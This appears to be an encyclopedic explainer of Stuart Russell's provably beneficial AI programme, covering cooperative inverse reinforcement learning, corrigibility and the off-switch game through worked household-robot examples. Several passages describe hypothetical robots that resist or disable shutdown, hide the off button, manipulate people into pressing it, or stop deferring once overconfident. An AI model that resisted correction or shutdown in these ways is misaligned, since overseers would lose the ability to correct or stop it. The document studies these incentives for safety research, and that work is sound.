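# Provably beneficial AI and its dependence on a correct model of humans

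## Learning what people want, and the promise of a proof

Provably beneficial AI is a research programme in computer science that Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have pursued since the mid-2010s. It concerns machines that work for a person without knowing at the outset what that person wants. Such a machine considers a range of possible goals, watches what the person does, and acts on its current estimate. The programme aims to prove mathematically that such a machine will help people and let them correct it. Researchers have proved some theorems towards this aim, but each assumes something about people, and much of the work since 2017 examines what happens when that assumption is false.

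### Why a fixed objective is dangerous

Designers usually build an AI by giving it a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation and action a number representing how much the human values it. The machine then searches for a policy, a plan for what to do in every situation it could meet, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which the objective is fixed and known to the machine.

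People are bad at writing the rule. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pairs the myth with an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt. The best policy for a robot in perfect working order is then to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, repeatedly. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a real laboratory case. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, to produce an electronic oscillator. One of the resulting designs used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers.

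In a January 2015 talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell warned that if a designer leaves something people care about out of the objective, the best policy for that objective will often push the omitted thing to an extreme. For example, a robot rewarded only for delivering coffee quickly loses no reward by scalding the cat.

A robot sent to fetch coffee has reason to avoid being switched off. As Russell put it in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a talk of January 2017, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Any policy that keeps the robot running therefore scores higher, even if its designer gave it no instinct for survival. Soares and his co-authors make the point about goals in general. A machine that maximises some function U compares futures by U, and a future in which its programmers have replaced U with a better goal usually scores badly, so the machine has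 reason to prevent the replacement. This remains true even if it learns that the programmers had meant the better goal all along, because it still maximises U.

### A machine that has to find out

In the same 2017 talk, Russell proposed an alternative. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, but it is initially uncertain what those values are. Its best source of information about them is what people do.

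Suppose a household robot does the shopping for one person, Nora, and every week it orders either coffee or tea. Her favourite is worth 2 units of reward to her, and the other drink is worth 0. The reward parameter, written θ, is which drink she prefers. Nora knows θ, but the robot does not. The reward space is the set of reward functions the robot treats as possible, here just "coffee person" and "tea person". The prior is the probability the robot assigns to each function before it has seen her do anything, here one half each.

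Now the robot watches her make coffee in the kitchen two mornings in a row. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It is "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and works out the behaviour. Russell used almost the same scene to explain IRL in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In his version, a robot sees its owner get up, grind some brown things in a noisy machine and end up looking happy, and it should conclude that coffee in the morning has value.

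The conclusion doesn't follow from the behaviour alone. The robot also needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their actions. The simplest is that Nora always makes the drink she prefers, so one morning is enough to reveal her preference. That assumption is too strong, because people make mistakes, especially when they are half asleep. A common weaker assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and the worse a random error would be, the less often they make it. The usual mathematical version, named after the physicist Boltzmann, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. For Nora, the weights are e² (about 7.4) for her favourite drink and e⁰ (1) for the other, so if she prefers coffee, she makes it on about 88 per cent of mornings.

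Under that model, each morning that Nora chooses coffee multiplies the odds that she is a "coffee person" by 7.4. Two such mornings take the odds from even to about 55 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. This revised probability is called the posterior. The robot orders coffee and expects a reward of 0.98 times 2, or 1.96. If Nora is in fact a tea person, she gets 0 and the regret is 2. Regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy for her true reward function.

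The robot's aim throughout is to maximise Nora's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors stress that the robot does not come to want coffee for itself, because a naive reading of IRL would have it copy the human's desires. They build this into a two-player game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which human and robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is.

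Uncertainty also makes correction useful to the robot. If it is unsure about the coffee, Nora's "stop" is information about what she wants, rather than the obstacle it would be if the robot were sure. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarizes this reasoning: a robot that treats the human's shutdown decision as evidence can have a practical reason to keep its off switch working. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the stronger claim that when the human is only boundedly rational, explicit uncertainty about the human's utility is necessary for the robot to stay under supervision. It may still be far from sufficient.

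### Three ways to be wrong about Nora

Misspecification is an error in the prior, the reward space or the human model, where the truth differs from what the robot assumes or lies outside what it can consider. The three kinds of error behave differently, which a single kitchen example can illustrate.

Evidence can correct a prior that leans the wrong way, but not one that gives the truth a probability of zero. If the robot begins 90 per cent sure that Nora prefers tea, the two mornings when she chose coffee still bring it round to 86 per cent for coffee. But if the designer has set the prior for tea to zero, Nora can make tea every day for a year and the robot will treat each cup as a slip, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

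An error in the reward space has much the same effect on a larger scale. Nora may be trying to give up caffeine and want the robot to order neither drink, but no reward function in the set represents that preference. The robot's probabilities for the two functions in the set must still add up to one, so it may grow confident about something false.

The human model can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose Nora prefers tea but makes coffee because the tea tin is empty. The robot assumes she had a free choice, becomes 98 per cent confident that she prefers coffee, and orders more of it. The tin stays empty, so next week she makes coffee again and the robot becomes more confident still. Its arithmetic is correct, but more observations of the same kind will only strengthen its false conclusion.

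### What it would take to be correctable

If errors like these are likely, people will want to be able to step in. Soares and his co-authors gave the field its word for a machine that lets them. A corrigible machine accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, evading or inviting them. They use the word broadly, so that it also covers not deceiving the programmers and repairing broken safety measures, but for the special case of a shutdown button they list exact demands. The machine's utility function (their term for what it maximises) must

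1. give it an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button;
2. give it no incentive to prevent the press;
3. give it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press;
4. give it an incentive to build subordinate or successor machines only insofar as those obey shutdown commands too.

A fifth requirement is that the machine should otherwise pursue its normal task. Without it, a robot that did nothing would meet the other four. Nayebi (2026) still takes the definition of corrigibility from this list.

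The reason for the third demand becomes clear when one tries to satisfy the second. The obvious design rewards the robot for shutting down when told. If the robot expects 10 units from an ordinary morning's work and the designer sets the reward for shutting down at 3, it gains by hiding the button, even if that interferes with the coffee. If the reward is 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by pouring boiling water on the floor until Nora does. Soares and his co-authors prove both results for a simple model with one action before the button and one after. In that model, a reward that exactly matches the value of carrying on removes both incentives, but they knew of no utility function that met every demand on the list.

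They also doubted that uncertainty would make a machine accept being turned off. Their example is a machine programmed to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left to find out what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. The programmers gave it the wrong goal, and its uncertainty about what satisfies people doesn't make it question that goal.

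A robot defers when it lets the human's decision settle what happens, including a decision to switch the robot off. Corrigibility is a stricter notion than deference. A robot may defer on a given occasion because it calculates that deferring serves its objective, and whether it keeps deferring then depends on that calculation.

### The word "provably"

The phrase "provably beneficial" is older than the CIRL theorems. Russell (2014) first called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment published on Edge.org on 14 November 2014. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk on the long-term future of AI in San Juan on 3 January 2015. One slide from the talk proposes "Provably* beneficial* AI" (the asterisks are in the original), followed by the question "Yes, but how?" That spring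 he told Quanta Magazine that the combination was "deliberately provocative", since proof and human values seem not to belong together. He hoped to prove that a machine could get most of our values right from our behaviour, and that with the basics in place it could not be very harmful.

The 2016 paper on CIRL ends by proposing that, instead of putting a purpose into the machine, we design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". This is a direction for research, and none of the three theorems in the body of the paper proves convergence.

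In January 2017 the phrase, now without its asterisks, became the title of two talks at a conference at Asilomar in California. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists them on the 4th and the 6th. In the second talk, Russell presented one theorem as proved and another as "desired". The proved theorem is that it is in the robot's interest to let the human switch it off, provided that the human will do so only when that leads to a better outcome by the human's own standards. The desired theorem is that "the human is provably better off with the robot".

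### What the robot expects and what people get

A theorem guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold. If they fail, the theorem remains true but no longer applies. Russell had explained this in the 2015 interview using air traffic control. An engineer writes down a conservative description of how aeroplanes can accelerate and proves that no two will collide. The result applies to real aeroplanes as long as they stay within that "envelope". Engineers can measure how hard an aeroplane accelerates, but nobody has comparable data for Nora.

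So it matters whose benefit a theorem concerns. "The robot's interest" means expected reward, an average weighted by the robot's own probabilities. Nora's benefit is what she actually receives. If the prior, the reward space and the human model are all correct, the two agree in the long run. Across many households that have had two coffee mornings, 98 per cent of owners are then coffee people. The average reward across all owners is 1.96, as their robots expect, though an individual owner may receive less.

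If every tea tin in town is empty, what the robots expect no longer agrees with what the owners receive. Everyone makes coffee, although half would rather have tea, and the average owner receives 1. The robots still expect 1.96. After a third morning they expect slightly more, but the owners still receive 1. A theorem about what the robot expects still holds, because it does not involve the tins.

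The gap can be much wider than in the breakfast example. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the robot's reward function. In the bad case, the robot takes an action that it values at 54 units, and the human loses 50.

Russell knew that people would not fit the assumptions neatly. His slides of January 2017 describe them as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous", under the heading "Reasons for working hard". Two years earlier, he had listed among the field's tasks an analysis of how much humans could lose depending on the error in the machine's estimate of their payoff. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, the first of the two Asilomar talks, he named as a current topic the related problem of what safety margin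 to allow when the robot may be unaware of some things people care about.

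## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: what its theorems prove (2016)

The 2016 paper on CIRL models scenes like Nora's kitchen as a game with exact rules. Its three theorems about this game concern how hard it is to solve, what the robot should do once it has stopped learning, and whether a person should behave as an ordinary IRL robot expects.

### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has these parts:

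- a set S of world states, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state s′ after both have acted in state s;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that gives the reward for each θ in the set;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the reward parameter, which both players know;
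- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a reward parameter θ drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward and see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the optimal pair maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ). Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though neither is an explicit goal.

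Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. This assumes a good deal, because Nora and her robot would have to agree on what each cup means before she knew which drink she liked.

The common prior is also odd. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, found it strange that both players know the distribution over θ, and suggested treating P₀ as simply the robot's own belief. The optimal pair of policies then maximises expected reward under the robot's belief, which may differ from the reward people actually get.

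### One planner instead of two

General algorithms for planning with two players who know different things take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information, so a coordinator who does not know θ can plan for both players. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make coffee if you prefer coffee, otherwise wait". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from what she does.

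Theorem 1 states that every CIRL game can be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single planner who cannot see part of the state. The POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, and for any policy pair in the game, it has a policy that earns the same total reward. It follows that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached that posterior. The theorem is about computation and would hold even if P₀ were unrealistic.

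### Paperclips and staples

The other two theorems concern apprenticeship, in which the robot first learns from the human and then works alone. In the paper's example, the human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

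Under Theorem 2, a robot working alone should maximise reward for the mean θ of its posterior. It will get no more information about θ, so it has to average the reward over its posterior, and because the reward here is linear in θ, that average equals the reward at the mean θ. Suppose the robot assumes that people make two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. It sees someone make two staples, acts as though θ were 1/6, makes 90 staples and expects them to be worth 75. If people in fact make two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, the 90 staples are worth an average of 67.5 to the people who make that choice. The theorem still holds, because it only covers what is best given the robot's posterior.

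Theorem 3 concerns ordinary IRL's assumption that the human is an expert demonstrator, who takes the most rewarding action on her own turn as if no robot were there. If πᴱ is that policy and br(π) is the best response to a policy π, then br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ in some games. In those games, even when the robot responds as well as possible to an expert, the human can do better by not acting as one.

The example proves that acting as an expert is not always the human's best choice. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only at exactly 1/2. The robot's best response is to copy her choice on a larger scale, making 90 of her favourite or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the pair end up with 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, they end up with 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better when θ is above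 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for example, making two staples leads to a total worth 46.92, while making one of each leads to 51.

| The human's policy | Her turn | The robot's turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | two staples, worth 1.02 | 90 staples, worth 45.9 | 46.92 |
| Teaching | one of each, worth 1 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. But teaching raises the total, averaged over every θ, only from 69 to about 69.3. Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the effect came from giving the players different actions. In this example it does, because if the robot could make only what the human can, one of each item would never be worth more than two of her favourite, and she would have no reason to teach.

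### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a larger problem. A human steers a robot around a grid for half the available steps, and then the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, with weights θ. They drew 500 values of θ and compared an expert with a teacher on each. The expert and the teacher were both programs, and more than one reviewer complained about the lack of real data or realistic cases.

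In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that square was. The teacher weighed the reward along its path against how well the path displayed the features that someone with its θ would favour. It visited both areas of high reward. Teaching led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward function, with both 3 and 10 features (p < 0.0001).

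The robot in this experiment wrongly modeled the human teacher as a more or less expert demonstrator. The error did no harm because the teacher knew how the robot would interpret each path.

A follow-up experiment varied λ, which sets how optimal the robot expects the human to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At λ = 0, the robot treats her behaviour as random and learns nothing from it. At very high values, it expects her to take exactly the best path. Many values of θ share the same best path, so she cannot show which one is hers.

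### What the theorems leave open

None of the three theorems proves that the robot will find the true θ. Θ may not contain the true θ, and even a complete Θ may contain several reward functions that fit the same behaviour. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell analyses a robot that may depart from a person's orders but whose model omits something the person cares about. He shows that the robot takes suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

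The theorems don't guarantee safe outcomes. A policy with the highest expected reward can still carry a small chance of disaster. The game also has no off switch, though the same researchers analyzed off switches in a separate paper. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He thought that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because their inference methods cannot track the kinds of uncertainty that matter for truly advanced systems.

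None of the theorems shows that real people will play their half of the optimal policy pair. The coordinator in Theorem 1 chooses both policies, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". They leave open how two independent players could arrive at compatible policies.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of the difficulty, in which a person presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Either button can mean either object, as long as the person and the robot follow the same convention. If their conventions differ, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. In another game, Hadfield-Menell found that purely communicative strategies can learn optimally but perform arbitrarily badly when the robot misreads the human's code.

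### Allowing the human to make mistakes

Fisac and colleagues replaced the perfectly rational human with a noisily rational one. A parameter β sets how rarely she errs, and she values each action by the total reward the team can expect after it. That total includes the reward from what the robot does after learning from her, so she tends to choose actions that teach it. The robot accounts for this when it interprets her actions.

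They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. At β = 5 the pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for an expert human with an ordinary IRL robot. At β = 1 both pairs did badly, at 29 and 24 per cent respectively. The simulated human behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, so these figures show how much teaching helps when the human model is right.

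*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the games faster to solve and allowed for more kinds of human error. Theorem 1 leaves the coordinator with |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| choices at each step, because it must consider every rule it could give the human. With four actions each and four recipes, that is 1,024 choices. The 2018 paper's algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so it has already computed the robot's response to each human action. It can therefore calculate the value of each human action for each θ, fill in the human's choice, and search only the robot's |Aᴿ| actions, four in this example. On a problem with three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

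The same step removes the need to assume that the human acts optimally. The calculation can use any rule π_H that turns the values of her actions into probabilities, including one that makes her noisily rational or biased towards waiting. But those values must take account of the robot's future behaviour, and the robot must know π_H, so the method assumes that the designer knows how people depart from optimal choices.

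Malik and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong model of the human. Averaged over four kinds of simulated human, the success rate ranged only from 66 to 77 per cent depending on the robot's model. Averaged over the four robot models, it ranged from 41 to 94 per cent depending on how the human behaved, and the humans who taught did best. In these simulations, whether the human taught mattered more than whether the robot had the right model of her.

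Computing power has since become less of an obstacle. Earlier work handled about ten reward parameters or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A larger reward space is less likely to omit the true reward, but it doesn't make the human model more accurate.

### Do people teach?

People change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found this in experiments, and even standard IRL algorithms learned more from people who were showing a task than from people who were just doing it. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 participants, 10 of whom had technical backgrounds. Participants were told which robot was programmed to expect teaching. That robot did clearly better only on the hardest task, which had five recipes, though 10 of the 12 participants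 preferred it.

A robot that expects teaching also takes a risk, because the person may not be teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared it with a literal robot, which assumes that people simply pursue their goal. They proved that a robot expecting teaching from a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot with a person who is. A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach therefore risks less by building the literal robot.

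They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had walked a character across coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and that their bonus would depend on the learner's score. Even with these participants, the literal robot identified the dangerous colours slightly more often, though the difference was not significant. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of these participants better than the literal model did.

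Milli and Dragan proved that one human model can predict people's actions better than another and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about their rewards. Prediction depends on how likely the model makes an action under the true reward function, but inference also depends on how likely it makes that action under other reward functions.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave people with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot each add one block to a stack. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, but the robot starts out only 25 per cent confident in A. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have done the same half the time, so its confidence in A rises only to 40 per cent,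 and it puts its own block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have been certain of B, so she gets B either way. A robot that expects her to teach it interprets the side block as a signal for A and builds A.

The proof that one action settles the matter applies in the limit of perfect rationality, and the people in Milli and Dragan's data were not close to that limit. The example still shows that the literal assumption has its own drawback, which a test of average accuracy can miss.

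Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, address the coordination problem in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). In their game the players meet over many rounds, and the human's preference may change between rounds. They prove that both players can learn as they go, with no prior agreement, until their average reward is at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. The robot needs only a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it must see the reward after every round. The human, such as Nora choosing her breakfast, has to run a particular algorithm that computes a joint plan from her past preferences, and then play her part of it.

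## The off-switch game: when a robot accepts being switched off (2016–2017)

A robot with a fixed goal has reason to stop people from switching it off, but the CIRL game contains no off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues added one in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and reduced the game to a single decision about one action. They asked when a robot that doesn't know what the action is worth to the human does better by leaving her able to switch it off.

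### Three moves and their payoffs

Suppose the robot has an action in mind, such as booking a hotel, and let U be what that action is worth to the human. She knows U. The robot has only a belief about it, in the form of a probability distribution. It may be unsure because it doesn't know her tastes, or because she knows some fact about the world that it lacks. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

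- act at once without giving her a say, for instance by disabling the switch, which is worth U;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Zero is only a baseline, so a negative U means the human would rather the robot did nothing. As in CIRL, the robot receives the same payoff as the human.

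Her behaviour enters as a function π(U), the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the robot's belief. The first part is what the robot expects from waiting, since it collects U when she allows the action and nothing when she doesn't. The part after the minus sign is the best it can do alone, which is to act if the action looks good on average and to switch itself off if it looks bad. If Δ is positive, the robot leaves the switch alone.

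The robot can gain by waiting only if π varies with U. Suppose instead that being switched off is a random event, and the human allows the action with a fixed probability p, whatever it is worth. Waiting is then worth p times E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so it never beats the better of the robot's other two moves. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare this case to the work of Soares and colleagues, whose designs could at best make a robot indifferent to the switch.

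### A rational human

Theorem 1 assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting then turns every bad outcome into a zero and leaves the good ones as they were. The proof compares waiting with each of the alternatives:

- waiting minus acting = E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0), the harm she prevents;
- waiting minus switching off = E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), the good she lets through.

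Neither quantity can be negative, and Δ is the smaller of them, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both quantities are above zero and waiting is strictly best.

Russell (2019) gives a numerical example in *Human Compatible*. Robbie, a robot, is Harriet's personal assistant and is considering booking an expensive hotel for her. It thinks the hotel's value to her, net of the price, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so Robbie would book if it had to decide alone. But there is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet will like the plan, and in that case its average value is 30. There is a 40 per cent chance that she won't, and then she switches Robbie off, which has a value of 0. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, or 8 more than booking. The extra 8 is the 40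 per cent chance of a bad hotel multiplied by the average harm of 20.

The same sum gives different answers for other beliefs:

| Robbie's belief about the hotel's value | Booking | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 60 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

If Robbie believes the plan's value to Harriet lies between −60 and 40, it would drop the plan if left to itself. It gains by waiting because Harriet may tell it to go ahead, so the theorem also covers a robot that would give up too easily. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses the range from −10 to 90 to show the effect of confidence. Robbie is then 90 per cent sure that Harriet will like the hotel, and it still prefers to ask, but only by half a unit.

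Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to a theorem about free information, a version of which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Looking at free evidence before making a choice either leaves the choice unchanged or leads to one the person considers better, so on average looking first does at least as well as choosing without the evidence. Harriet's decision gives Robbie one piece of evidence, whether U is above or below zero, which is all it needs to choose between booking and doing nothing. Neth points out that the analogy is limited because a person can ignore evidence, while a robot that defers has to do what Harriet decides, even if her signal was misleading.

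If Harriet is rational, the robot's waiting is best for her whatever the value of U, which is a stronger result than the theorem states. She gets the larger of U and 0, regardless of the probabilities the robot assigns to U. Waiting is good for her because she judges well, while the robot's uncertainty only gives it a motive to wait. A wrong prior therefore can't hurt her as long as the robot waits, but it can remove the robot's reason to wait.

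### A robot that is already sure

The motive to wait disappears when the robot is certain of U. By Corollary 1, if the robot's belief puts all its weight on a single value of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. If Robbie is sure that the hotel is worth 10, booking it yields 10. Waiting also yields 10 if Harriet never errs, but only 9.9 if she wrongly refuses one time in a hundred. Robbie has nothing to learn from her, so her involvement cannot improve the outcome.

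Even with a rational human, a robot without uncertainty does equally well by deferring or deciding for itself. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved that, in their version of the game, such a robot never defers, even to a rational human, if communicating lowers its payoff at all. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for consulting them.

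They also observe that these results depend on whether the robot is certain, meaning its belief is a single point, and not on whether it is right. To see what this means for a robot that learns from data, they drew 1,000 utility functions at random and gave a simulated robot 30 noisy comparisons from each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, by any of three methods, sometimes did.

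### Toddlers and other imperfect judges

No one is perfectly rational, and some people are far from it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car already has a clear goal, and the child's decision would be almost no evidence of whether something had gone wrong.

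To analyse such cases, they assume a noisily rational human with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how error-prone she is, so it runs in the opposite direction to the β in Fisac's kitchen experiment. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her decision approaches the toss of a coin. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then gives the incentive to wait as

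Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(correction)

A correction is any decision by the human that overrides what the robot would have done alone. She corrects the robot by switching it off if μ is positive, and by letting it go ahead if μ is negative. If her corrections were unrelated to U, the robot would expect to lose |μ|Pr(correction) from them.

The other product, σ²E[π′], is what the robot gains because her decision depends on how good the action is. The slope π′ is the rise in her probability of allowing the action when the action gets slightly better, and the variance σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about the action's value. Her judgement is therefore worth most when the robot is very uncertain and her decision responds sharply to the action's value.

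The formula follows from a standard identity. If X is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E[Xf(X)] = μE[f(X)] + σ²E[f′(X)] for any suitably smooth function f. Substituting π for f gives the value of waiting as μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 then gives the two terms of the theorem.

Two cases show how the terms trade off. In the first, Robbie has a normal belief about the hotel's value with mean 10 and standard deviation 30, and Harriet has a β of 5, at which she would turn down a hotel worth 10 to her about 12 per cent of the time. The gain from her judgement is 10.9 and the loss from her interference is 3.7, so waiting beats booking by about 7. If she never erred, the margin would be 7.6. In the second, the car values the trip to preschool at 10 with a standard deviation of only 1, and puts the toddler's β at 50, at which the child would stop a trip worth 10 about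 45 per cent of the time. The gain is 0.005 and the loss is 4.5, so the car keeps driving.

For a noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β, so a person can be uninformative in two ways. If β is large, her decisions depend little on U. If she almost always gives the same answer, π(1 − π) is close to zero, and the robot learns little from her answer because it could have predicted it. If she were more likely to allow an action the worse it was, E[π′] would be negative and the robot would never wait for her. When μ is exactly 0, the robot has no preferred option for her to override, so the loss term is zero and waiting is best however noisy she is.

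Most people will agree that the car should not defer to the toddler. Russell agrees, and says of a robot that defers less to an erratic human that "this is as it should be". But the β in the formula is the car's estimate. If the car assigns a β of 50 to a competent adult who has noticed smoke from the bonnet, the arithmetic is the same and the car drives on.

### The price of too much doubt

Uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to wait, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer should make every robot as uncertain as possible. In their test, the designer programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how U is distributed across all customers, perhaps from market research, and expects each customer to give the robot a noisy indication of her own U. The designer can keep the robot uncertain by programming it to treat these indications as noisier than they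 are.

Customers received the most value on average when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Beyond that point, more uncertainty made the robot more likely to wait and less useful. Its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

If the robot had only one possible action and the customer never erred, extra doubt would do no harm, because waiting would be best whatever the robot believed. Extra doubt does harm when the customer makes mistakes, because a robot that overstates its own ignorance defers to her on decisions it would have got right. It also does harm when the robot has to choose what to propose. A robot that pays little attention to Harriet's hints about quiet hotels may propose a noisy one. She can refuse it, but she still won't have a quiet one. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard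 to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### What Robbie expects and what Harriet gets

Every average in Δ is taken over the robot's belief. As long as that belief is accurate, Robbie's decision not to ask can be good for people too. Suppose asking takes 1 unit of Harriet's time. If Robbie believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, it gains only half a unit from her answer, so it books without asking. If the belief is accurate across many Harriets, one in ten gets a hotel she dislikes, but they receive 40 on average, compared with 39.5 if Robbie had asked. Russell accepts this consequence. The more of Harriet's time asking takes, the more uncertain Robbie has to be before it asks her.

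In the bottom row of the table, Robbie believes the hotel is worth between 10 and 60 to her. Suppose it is actually worth −30, perhaps because it stands beside the clinic where her mother died. If Robbie asked, she would refuse and lose nothing. But Robbie expects 35 whether it asks or not, so Δ is zero. Theorem 1 still holds, because it guarantees a strict incentive to ask only for a robot that thinks the plan might be bad.

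Almost any drawback to asking will now make Robbie book the room without asking. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, waiting is worth 34. If asking doesn't reduce the payoff but Robbie suspects that Harriet wrongly refuses one good plan in a hundred, waiting is worth 34.65. In both cases Robbie books the room expecting Harriet to gain 35, but she loses 30.

A robot can also arrive at this kind of false certainty by learning, if its prior excludes the truth. In one of Russell's examples, Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents, but Robbie is sure from the start that the value is between 25 and 75 cents. Robbie becomes convinced that it is 25 cents, the closest value its prior allows, and stops asking permission or offering her the off switch. If its prior had included 12 cents, Robbie would also have stopped asking eventually, but only after it had learned what she wanted.

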